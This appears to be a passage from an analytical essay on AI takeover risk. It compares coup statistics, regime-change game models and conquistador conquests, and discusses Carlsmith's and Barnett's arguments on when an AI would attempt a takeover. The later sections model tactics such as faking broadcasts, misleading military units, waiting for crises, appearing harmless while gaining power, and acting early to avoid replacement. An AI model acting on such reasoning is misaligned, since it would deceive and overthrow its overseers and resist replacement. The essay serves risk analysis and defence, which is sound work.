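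If Singh is right, chance can have large effects during a coup's first hours. A broken transmitter may ruin a coup that would have succeeded, and a false rumor of victory may save one that would have failed. Foreign governments can also affect the outcome. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Coups and Other Irregular Leadership Changes* (2026) warns American officials that declaring a coup too early can turn an unstable attempt into an accomplished fact. But the government starts with an advantage, because most officers expect the others to follow the usual orders until one side convinces them that it will win. If they hear nothing from either side, the coup will probably fail.

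### What success rates measure

The political scientists Powell and Thyne keep the standard list of coups. They count illegal and overt attempts by the military or other elites within the state to unseat the sitting executive, and they call an attempt successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. The list has 491 attempts from 1950 to 2023, as tabulated in *coups and regimes*, and 245 of them (49.9%) succeeded.

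Powell and Thyne have since provisionally added an attempt in Niger on August 29, 2026. According to allAfrica's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (2026), soldiers fought forces loyal to the ruling junta in the capital for several hours before the defense ministry said it had regained control. Powell and Thyne expect to revise their data substantially, but a few recent cases would hardly change the overall success rate, since even ten more failures would lower it only to 49%.

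The measured success rate of coups depends on what counts as an attempt. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* lists 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies from 1945 to early 2026. The success rate is 54% without the conspiracies and 41% with them. Neither figure includes undiscovered plots that the plotters abandoned.

A success rate of about half may suggest that chance doesn't favor incumbents much. But plotters choose whether and when to act. "Coups are launched, not drawn," writes Capozza, in *When Coups Win*, who argues that the success rate measures the plotters' own balance of risk and reward and reveals nothing about the regimes they attack. If victory is worth B to a plotter, and failure costs C, he should act when his chance of success, p, satisfies

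pB > (1 − p)C, or p > C/(B + C).

A plotter who would lose as much from failure as he would gain from success acts if his chance of success is above 50%. If he would lose three times as much as he would gain, he waits until it is above 75%. Harsher punishment could therefore make coups rarer while raising their success rate. Capozza's account would also explain why the success rate has barely moved while attempts have become much less common.

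The success rate of coup attempts can greatly overstate the chance that a typical group would succeed. Suppose that 900 of a thousand groups of discontented officers have a 2% chance of success and 100 have a 50% chance. If only those 100 act, about half of the attempts succeed, although the average chance across all the groups is about 7%. Successful coups have occurred in only about 2% of country-years since 1950, but that doesn't show that takeover is hard, because in most of those years nobody tried.

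Plotters don't always judge their odds well, and they can't always wait for better ones. In Venezuela, all 13 attempts on Powell and Thyne's list failed. If each had had a 50% chance of success, all 13 would fail only about once in 8,000 times. Some plotters act despite bad odds because they expect to be purged. Idi Amin seized power in Uganda in 1971 while the president was trying to remove him from his command. We can't use a success rate that mixes careful plotters with deluded and desperate ones to judge how likely any particular challenger is to win.

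### Estimates from the coup record

Baker and colleagues try to get behind the success rate by fitting a regime-change game to the Cline Center's data. They cover about 130 countries from 1950 to 2021 and count 839 country-years with a coup, 376 of them successful. In their model, a coup begins whenever the expected benefit to participants, b, is positive. Others then decide whether to join, using noisy private estimates of the regime's strength. If failure costs 1 and the noise is slight, the regime falls when its strength is at most

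b/(1 + b).

This is the earlier threshold t, expressed in terms of payoffs. A participant who gains b from success and loses 1 from failure needs a probability of success of at least t = 1/(1 + b).

They find that coups offer smaller benefits, and so are attempted less often, in countries with higher incomes, faster growth, longer-lived regimes and more democracy. Regime strength is harder to estimate because the only evidence about it comes from years when someone attempted a coup. Regimes that take measures to prevent coups even tend to be weaker, perhaps because governments adopt these measures when they feel threatened.

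Their estimates also suggest that potential participants know much less than the simplest theory assumes. The typical error in a person's estimate of regime strength is about 1 to 1.75 times the typical variation in strength that observable conditions don't explain, depending on the version of the model. At those values, a sensible person would give her own estimate between a half and a quarter of the weight, and give the rest to what people generally believe about such regimes. A government's reputation could then protect it for some time after its real strength had declined.

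To estimate how history would have differed if people had had better information, the researchers then raise an index of information reliability by one standard deviation and rerun a sample with 398 coups. The number of successful coups stays at about 173. Mismatches, in which participation is high although the coup fails or low although it succeeds, fall from 0.75% of coups to 0.35%. If this is right, less noise would have helped people avoid joining doomed coups but would hardly have changed who won.

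That would be important evidence against the asymmetry claim, but it is fragile. The fall in mismatches amounts to one or two coups out of 398. The number of attempts can't change in this exercise, because attempts in the model depend only on the benefits of success. If plotters choose when to act, as Capozza argues, better information would lead some to call off hopeless coups and others to take opportunities they would have missed.

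The data on participation are also weak. Nobody has counted how many people joined each coup, so Baker and colleagues assume at least 90% participation in coups labeled "popular" and at most 10% in those labeled "conspiratorial". All 198 conspiratorial coups failed, but the Cline Center counts thwarted conspiracies as coup events, so many of these were probably plots that the government stopped before anyone could join. Excluding the conspiratorial coups raises the success rate in the data from 45% to 59%. The estimates of how noisy people's information is depend on these labels, so they are much less reliable than the findings about income and democracy.

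### A challenger that needs few followers

Coup statistics describe people who already hold positions in the state. Eschenauer-Engler and Herre (2026) report in *Coup leaders* that soldiers lead most coups and that high-ranking officers are the largest group among the leaders. A general who wins inherits a working army and civil service, and most of their members keep doing their jobs. An AI that wanted to end human control would be attempting something much larger than replacing a president, so the 50% success rate of coups is almost no evidence about its chances.

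Singh's account of how coups work applies better to AI. Capozza adds that a coup depends on arms, command and closeness to the center of power, and that numbers alone don't help. An AI outside the chain of command would be more like the corporal, but one that already relayed an army's orders or ran its communications would have some of a general's advantages, even with no human supporters. It could tell each unit that the others had changed sides.

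The closest formal model is in Lukyanov and Makhmudova (2025), in *Public Communication in Regime Change games*. They add a share α of committed attackers, who attack whatever they think of the odds. They mean human partisans, but machines under a challenger's control could play the same part. If the others know how many there are, the regime falls when its strength is below

θ* = 1 − t(1 − α).

If attacking costs 0.8, a regime with a strength of 0.3 is safe when there are no committed attackers, because the threshold for survival is 0.2. If a quarter of the possible attackers are committed, the threshold rises to 0.4 and the regime falls. The committed quarter couldn't have toppled it alone, but their presence makes joining safer for everyone else who knows about them. If the challenger keeps its forces secret until the last moment, nobody else joins and the committed quarter loses. An AI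 that wants people to change sides therefore has to give up some secrecy.

If α alone reaches θ, the challenger doesn't need anyone to join, and the takeover becomes a contest of strength, like some conquests by small groups. Officers' expectations of one another then no longer protect the government. If the challenger's machines reliably follow the plan, those expectations can't undo the challenger either, because the plan no longer depends on a colonel keeping his nerve. Noise could still break equipment or spoil an irreversible step. The challenger would also still need people to obey afterward, unless machines could run the power stations, mines and chip factories too.

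An AI could also try to fake the public signals that people use to coordinate, such as a president's resignation speech. The Council on Foreign Relations already treats false information spread with the help of AI as part of the struggle over a coup. Such a fake might well work the first time. After several, people would stop trusting broadcasts, including genuine appeals from the government, and rely on their own judgment. In the simple game, this would protect a regime that is strong or dangerous to attack and bring down one that is neither.

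Defenders would also gain if AI let them manage with fewer followers. A ruler whose police and clerks are machines that reliably obey has less to fear from a sudden change in expectations. But whoever controls the machines has this advantage, so a fault or a hidden instruction in them could replace the colonel as the weak point.

People may also be the attackers in the game. Early on, one operator with access to the switch may be able to shut down a dangerous system without anyone else's agreement. Once many companies and governments depend on AI systems, anyone who disconnects alone may lose business or security to those who don't. The AI-run arrangement is then the status quo, and people who want control back have to act together. If each of them loses 90% of what success would be worth by disconnecting, and each has only a private estimate of how many others are needed, the formula implies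 that they will succeed only if a tenth of them would be enough.

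## Strong and weak challengers, and when to act

Whether noise protects a defender depends partly on who would win without it. In the tennis club, snow on the night of the meeting is bad luck for a challenger whom most members support. But if most members prefer the chair, snow may be her best hope, because it could keep enough of his supporters at home.

### One contest or ten

Suppose everything depends on a single contest. Let m be the challenger's margin, meaning its strength minus the strength that victory requires, and let σ be the typical size of the noise. The challenger wins if its margin plus the noise is above zero. If the noise follows a bell curve centered on zero, the chance of winning is

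P = Φ(m/σ),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. A weak challenger with a margin of −2 wins 2% of the time if σ is 1 and 16% of the time if σ is 2. For a strong challenger with a margin of +2, the same increase in noise cuts the chance of winning from 98% to 84%. Noise moves both challengers toward 50%, so in a single contest it helps whichever side is weaker.

Now suppose the challenger has to win ten such contests in a row, and one defeat ends the campaign.

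| Challenger's margin | One contest, σ = 1 | One contest, σ = 2 | Ten in a row, σ = 1 | Ten in a row, σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2% | 16% | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| +2 | 98% | 84% | 79% | 18% |
| +4 | over 99.9% | 98% | over 99.9% | 79% |

As noise grows, each contest becomes more like a coin toss, and the chance of winning ten coin tosses in a row is about one in a thousand. Noise can raise a weak challenger's chance of ten straight wins only up to that level, but it can lower a strong challenger's chance by much more. The claims that noise helps the underdog and that it ruins long plans can therefore both be true. The help matters most when one contest decides everything, and the harm matters most when a strong challenger needs many separate wins.

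The asymmetry claim is most persuasive when the challenger is the kind of AI that takeover stories usually describe, which could beat people at almost anything but has to beat them many times. It is least persuasive when a weak challenger makes a single gamble. A strong enough challenger can also overcome the noise, since one with a margin of +4 still wins ten noisy contests in a row 79% of the time. Barak and Edelman imagine two firms that they expect to be about equally good. The margin between them would be near zero, where noise doesn't change the odds.

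### What the model assumes

In the model, a single number measures how far ahead a side is, that number stays constant, and luck in one contest is independent of luck in the next. Extreme luck is also assumed to be as rare as it is under a bell curve. If it is more common, a very weak challenger has a better chance than the formula predicts.

A challenger is more likely to win all ten contests if the same luck, such as a long famine, affects several of them, just as a plan is more likely to succeed if the same luck affects several of its steps. If the same luck applies to all ten contests, the strong challenger wins them all 84% of the time when σ is 2, instead of 18%.

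The outcome also depends on whether a side can make up for a defeat. If only the total score over ten contests counts, good and bad luck largely cancel out. With σ at 2, the strong challenger then wins more than 99.9% of the time and the weak one less than 0.1%. A long war of attrition therefore favors the stronger side, but that side can still lose if its plan requires winning all ten contests.

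Finally, victories can change the margin. Suppose σ is 1 and the first contest is even, but the challenger's margin grows by half a unit with every win. It wins all ten contests 26% of the time, compared with 0.1% if the margin stays at zero. Nearly all the risk comes in the first four contests. Doubling the noise lowers the chance of winning all ten from 26% to 10%. Chance therefore still hurts a challenger that grows as it wins, but much less than it hurts one whose margin doesn't grow.

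### Three conquests

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo thinks real conquests often grow this way. His *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020) describes three small European forces that quickly seized large territories in the sixteenth century, although their technology was only moderately better than their opponents'.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. He took the Aztec emperor hostage in the capital, Tenochtitlan, then marched to the coast and defeated a Spanish force twice the size of his own that had come to arrest him. In the summer of 1520 the people of the capital besieged his men, who fought their way out with heavy losses. Cortés took refuge with the Tlaxcalans, enemies of the Aztecs, and smallpox spread through the country. When he made his final assault in May 1521, he had about 1,000 Spaniards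 and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies.

Francisco Pizarro entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers, during a civil war and an epidemic. He invited the emperor to a meeting, ambushed him and ruled through him for several months. He then killed the emperor and allied with some of the Inca generals.

Afonso de Albuquerque set out to seize the ports that controlled trade in the Indian Ocean, usually with about a thousand Portuguese soldiers. He also relied on local allies, but neither epidemics nor civil war explains his success, and some of his opponents had more cannons than he did.

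In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo calls conquest a diplomatic process of convincing people to obey. A conqueror can start small, because each victory brings allies for the next battle and some rivals change sides without a fight. He concludes that an AI wouldn't need to be stronger than the rest of the world combined to take over. It might advise one group of people in a war against others and end up as the real ruler. The Tlaxcalans' fate gives this some support, since the Spanish later broke their treaties with the allies who had won the war for them.

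These cases are a good reason not to judge a challenger's margin by counting only its own soldiers. Spaniards made up about 1% of the army that took Tenochtitlan. Cortés may have started with a margin well below zero, but by the final assault he led one of two large armies of roughly equal size. He had to survive several earlier contests first, and Kokotajlo agrees that the conquistadors came close to destruction more than once.

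### The historians' objections

Far Outliers' *Germs and Steel, Not Guns, Aided Early Conquistadors* (2012) quotes the historian Matthew Restall, who attributes the Spanish victories to disease, divisions among the native peoples and steel swords. He thinks the expeditions would very probably have failed if any one of these had been missing, and adds that both sides in Mexico knew the war was "a close-run thing". In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, Restall also rejects the idea that a few outnumbered Spaniards brought down great empires at astonishing speed. Kokotajlo's own account of Peru fits this, since the Spanish did not completely dominate the region until 1572, forty years after Pizarro arrived.

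Kokotajlo gives disease a smaller role. When readers raised it, he replied that smallpox struck the Aztec capital only after Cortés had fled, that it also killed Cortés's allies, and that Cortés still had to fight a huge army to get back in. Even if Kokotajlo is right, the epidemic was a shock that neither side could have planned. It hit the whole region, but the Aztecs had an empire to hold together, and Cortés could gain from disorder.

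The more serious problem is that people remember successful conquerors and forget the ones who failed. If twenty expeditions set out, each with an independent 10% chance of success, there is an 88% chance that at least one succeeds. A reader who hears only about the winners could easily think the odds were good.

Kokotajlo denies that he picked his cases for their success. He had predicted from the cases of Cortés and Pizarro that he would find similar conquerors from that time, and then found Afonso. He also says there weren't many failed attempts, since the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas and both fell. In reply to a question after the talk, he guessed that between six and twelve failed parties of conquistadors had wandered around the Americas, found little and died of starvation or something similar.

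Restall, by contrast, says that failed expeditions outnumbered successful ones. His examples include the early attempts to conquer Yucatán, campaigns in the mountains of Oaxaca and a journey into the Amazon. Kokotajlo could answer that most of these parties never reached an empire, so they don't show what happens when a small force attacks one. But a party that starves in the jungle has failed at an early step of its plan, partly through bad luck. The asymmetry claim is about that kind of failure, and leaving out such parties makes the venture look safer than it was.

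Afonso also failed more often than Kokotajlo suggests when he writes that Afonso had carried out his plan by 1513. *Reassessing Portuguese military superiority in Asia in the sixteenth century* (de Jesus 2021) dates the conquest of Hormuz to 1515 and reports that the 1513 attack on Aden failed. A campaign against Hormuz had also failed in 1507. Afonso took Goa in February 1510, lost it in May and retook it in November. At Aden his scaling ladders broke under the weight of his men, and he later admitted that he would have attacked elsewhere if he had scouted the city first, so that defeat was partly due to carelessness rather than noise.

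Afonso could keep trying because a defeat on land seldom ended his campaign. His men could retreat to their ships, and reinforcements came from Portugal. He therefore resembles a challenger with a low risk of exposure more than one who must succeed at every step on the first try. Cortés, by contrast, had destroyed his ships, and a decisive defeat would probably have ended his campaign.

De Jesus also finds that Portuguese superiority depended heavily on the navy. In 1547 about 1,800 Portuguese advanced on a Gujarati army of around 5,000, which began to retreat. The Portuguese commander realized that the sultan wanted to draw his men away from their boats, and turned back. A force that was strong on the shore could be weak a few miles inland. Similarly, an AI far ahead in hacking might have a negative margin in a contest that required it to hold a power station.

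Other scholars doubt that Europeans often conquered strong states. J. C. Sharman argues in *Myths of military revolution* that before the Industrial Revolution, Europeans expanded by winning local support and, above all, by deferring to powerful non-European states. According to *Empires of the Weak* in the Asian Review of Books, Europeans held at best some coastal ports outside the Americas until well into the eighteenth century, often only because the local ruler allowed it.

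The conquests show that a small challenger can take over a much larger society when it finds allies and its opponents are in disorder. We can't tell from them how often this happens, because nobody has a full list of the attempts. We also don't know how much of the conquerors' skill an AI could match. Kokotajlo attributes much of their success to experience, since the Spanish had already conquered the Canary Islands and Pizarro could copy Cortés. A first AI takeover would have no such precedent, although he suggests that greater intelligence might make up for this.

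### Whether an attempt is worth the risk

If Sharman is right, Europeans usually chose to make deals with powerful states rather than attack them. An AI would face a similar choice, which the philosopher Joe Carlsmith analyzes in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024).

Carlsmith begins with what an AI would need before takeover could make sense to it. It has to make plans, stick to them and include takeover among the options it considers. It must also care about what happens in the world over a long enough period for a takeover to succeed and be useful. An AI that only wants to deliver a coffee in the next five minutes gains nothing from a plan that takes a year. How far ahead an AI cares is different from METR's time horizon.

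An AI that meets these conditions still has to weigh its options. Suppose that winning is worth V to it, after subtracting whatever it dislikes about the things it must do to win. Failing is worth F, and its best option that doesn't involve takeover is worth N. If its chance of success is p, it should try only if

pV + (1 − p)F > N, or p > (N − F)/(V − F).

In *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* (2025), Carlsmith describes an employee who could hack her company's payment system and steal about $10 million. She thinks she has a 50% chance of getting away with it, but she would then have to live on the run. If she rates failure at 0, success at 100 and her present life at 60, she needs a 60% chance of success for the theft to be worth trying, so she stays honest. If her dislike of lying and stealing lowers the value of success to 80, she needs a 75% chance.

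Suppose an AI has the same ratings of 0, 100 and 60, and a margin of +2. If it needs to win only one contest, it will attempt a takeover whether σ is 1 or 2, because even its 84% chance when σ is 2 is good enough. If it needs to win ten in a row, it will try when σ is 1, with a 79% chance, but the extra noise will deter it when σ is 2, because its chance falls to 18%.

Noise can also provoke an attempt. A weak AI with a margin of −2 might expect its developers to replace it soon, and so value not trying at only 10. It would then need a 10% chance of success to make trying worthwhile. When σ is 1, its chance in a single contest is 2%, so it does nothing. When σ is 2, its chance is 16%, so it tries. It would act despite poor odds because it has little to lose, like coup plotters who expect a purge.

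Defenders who are far ahead should want any contest to be predictable, especially if their opponents are desperate. Those who are behind may gain from confusion, for example by keeping some of their safeguards secret. Defenders can also give an AI more of what it wants when it cooperates, which raises the chance of success it would need before rebelling. Carlsmith points out that people prevent crime both by making it unlikely to succeed and by teaching children that it is wrong, and he expects a similar mixture to work for AI.

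Carlsmith thinks that the classic arguments for AI risk leave out this calculation because they assume an AI so powerful that it could take over very easily in many different ways. Such an AI hardly needs to consider failure. He discusses a case from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which an AI told to make one paperclip takes over the world to check and recheck that it has succeeded. If the AI is already 99.9% sure that it has made the paperclip, takeover can raise that probability by at most 0.1 percentage points. If there is a 1% chance that people respond by shutting the AI down and destroying the paperclip, it does better by not trying to take over.

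Chance can also reduce the value of winning. A challenger might want to rule a peaceful, prosperous kingdom but not a nuclear wasteland. If a war could easily get out of control, V is lower, and the challenger needs a better chance of success.

Carlsmith doesn't claim that these considerations make people safe. He finds it "disturbingly plausible" that if AI improves extremely fast, the first superintelligence will be able to take over easily. But he stresses that it would arrive in a world unlike today's, with many slightly weaker AI systems, some of which might be guarding against it. He also warns that those guards could seek power themselves, together or separately.

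As Carlsmith says, all of this assumes that AI systems judge their chances fairly well. If they don't, noise in their estimates can cause attempts that a better-informed AI would avoid. Suppose a hundred AI systems each have a 30% chance of success and would act if they thought it was above 60%. If their estimates are typically off by 10 percentage points, independently of each other, there is about a 13% chance that at least one overestimates its chance by enough to act. The attempt would probably fail, but it could still do great damage.

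### Barnett's case for compromise

In the comments on Carlsmith's 2024 essay, the AI researcher Matthew Barnett argues that violent takeover would usually be a bad choice even for an AI that doesn't share human values. Such an AI could sell its labor, grow rich lawfully and buy what it wants, such as an enormous number of paperclips. War would be more wasteful, and also riskier because other AI systems would fight back if a takeover threatened their goals, and someone might discover the plot too early. Barnett also expects any future war for control of the world to be between mixed coalitions of humans and AI systems, rather than between humans and AI.

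Barnett's argument resembles a standard account of why countries avoid war. Suppose the world's resources are worth 100, an AI would win a war for all of them 98% of the time, and each side would lose 10 by fighting. The AI would get 88 from war on average, so it would do better with any reliable deal that gives it more. People could keep up to 12. If noise cuts the AI's chance of winning to 84%, it would average only 74 from war, and people could keep up to 26. Noise therefore improves people's bargaining position against a stronger AI even if nobody fights.

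Kokotajlo replied that Barnett was denying that takeover would be easy, since he was pointing to its losses and the risk of failure. Barnett answered that takeover could be easy and still not worth it. As people become easier to defeat, he argued, the advantage of defeating them over compromising with them may also shrink. In the example, if the AI is certain to win and would lose only 1 by fighting, it still prefers any reliable deal that gives it more than 99. But such a deal leaves very little for people, and an AI that could use the resources of other planets might consider the losses from a war on Earth trivial.

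A deal must also be reliable. People might promise an AI property rights and later tax its wealth away. An AI that is gaining power might accept a fair share today and demand nearly everything once nobody can resist. If either side expects the other to break the deal, it may prefer to fight now. Barnett thinks societies could reduce this danger by giving AI systems legal rights, but those rights would protect the systems only as long as someone enforced them.

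Another commenter expected AI systems to value the best peaceful option at close to zero, because their goals would have almost nothing in common with ours. In that case N is close to F, and even a small chance of success justifies an attempt. The commenter also predicted that an AI that could not yet win would choose plans that look harmless while improving its position. This is a serious objection, because peaceful behavior from such an AI would be evidence only about its current odds.

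Barnett objects that if different values were enough to make powerful agents attack, there would have been far more violent takeovers in history. He notes that most people on Earth don't share his values, yet they haven't seized what he has. But human rivals are seldom so unequal that one can defeat all the others without heavy losses. Cortés's conquest of Mexico shows what can happen when a newcomer with different aims finds a chance to win, even if he isn't sure of winning.

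Kokotajlo and Barnett also disagree about which takeovers matter. Kokotajlo worries about peaceful ones too, such as AI systems spreading an ideology so persuasive that people willingly starve so that a robot economy can grow. Barnett concedes that his argument doesn't cover a future in which people voluntarily hand over control. The case for compromise is most convincing for an AI that is unsure of winning, has strong rivals and can get much of what it wants by trading. That description may well fit the first AI systems able to attempt a takeover better than later ones.

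### Waiting or acting early

An AI that decides against an attempt today may try later, when its odds may have changed. Suppose its margin is zero now and grows by one unit a year. Each year there is also some chance that its developers replace it or discover what it intends, which counts as losing. The table shows how its overall chance of winning a single contest depends on how long it plans to wait.

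| Yearly risk of losing the opportunity | Noise | Act now | Wait 1 year | Wait 2 years | Wait 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | σ = 1 | 50% | 76% | 79% | 73% |
| 10% | σ = 2 | 50% | 62% | 68% | 68% |
| 30% | σ = 1 | 50% | 59% | 48% | 34% |
| 30% | σ = 2 | 50% | 48% | 41% | 32% |

With a 10% yearly risk, the AI does best to wait about two years at either noise level. With a 30% risk, it does best to wait a year if σ is 1 but act immediately if σ is 2. Growing stronger improves a challenger's odds less when luck matters more, so the challenger has less reason to risk waiting. Frequent replacement of AI systems could therefore lead some of them to make early attempts, though these would be less likely to succeed than attempts by systems with years to prepare.

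A challenger whose lead is shrinking has even more reason to hurry. An attempt with a margin of +2 this year has a better chance than one with a margin of +1 next year, whatever the level of noise. By 1546 a Portuguese official had counted more than 130 smuggled Portuguese cannons in the kingdoms around Cochin, and de Jesus finds that the Portuguese advantage had declined since the first decades of the century. If an AI's lead over rival systems lasted only months, it might have to act before it was ready or give up the attempt.

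Noise also helps a patient challenger, which may not be able to predict a crisis but can often see when one has begun. Suppose the challenger's margin is normally −2, and each year brings a 10% chance of a crisis that raises it to +1. If σ is 1 and the challenger attacks in an ordinary year, it wins 2% of the time. If it can wait up to ten years and attacks only during a crisis, it has a 65% chance of seeing a crisis and a 55% chance of winning overall. If it also runs a 10% risk of discovery in each year without a crisis, its chance of winning can't exceed 44%, however long it waits.

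Pizarro happened to reach Peru during a civil war that he hadn't caused. A challenger that watches for such moments needs less luck than he did, because it can choose when to act, while the defender must always be ready. Waiting for an opening partly reverses the advantage that Clausewitz thought defenders gain when attackers let time pass. Defenders can respond by keeping reserves for emergencies and refusing to give AI systems new powers during them.
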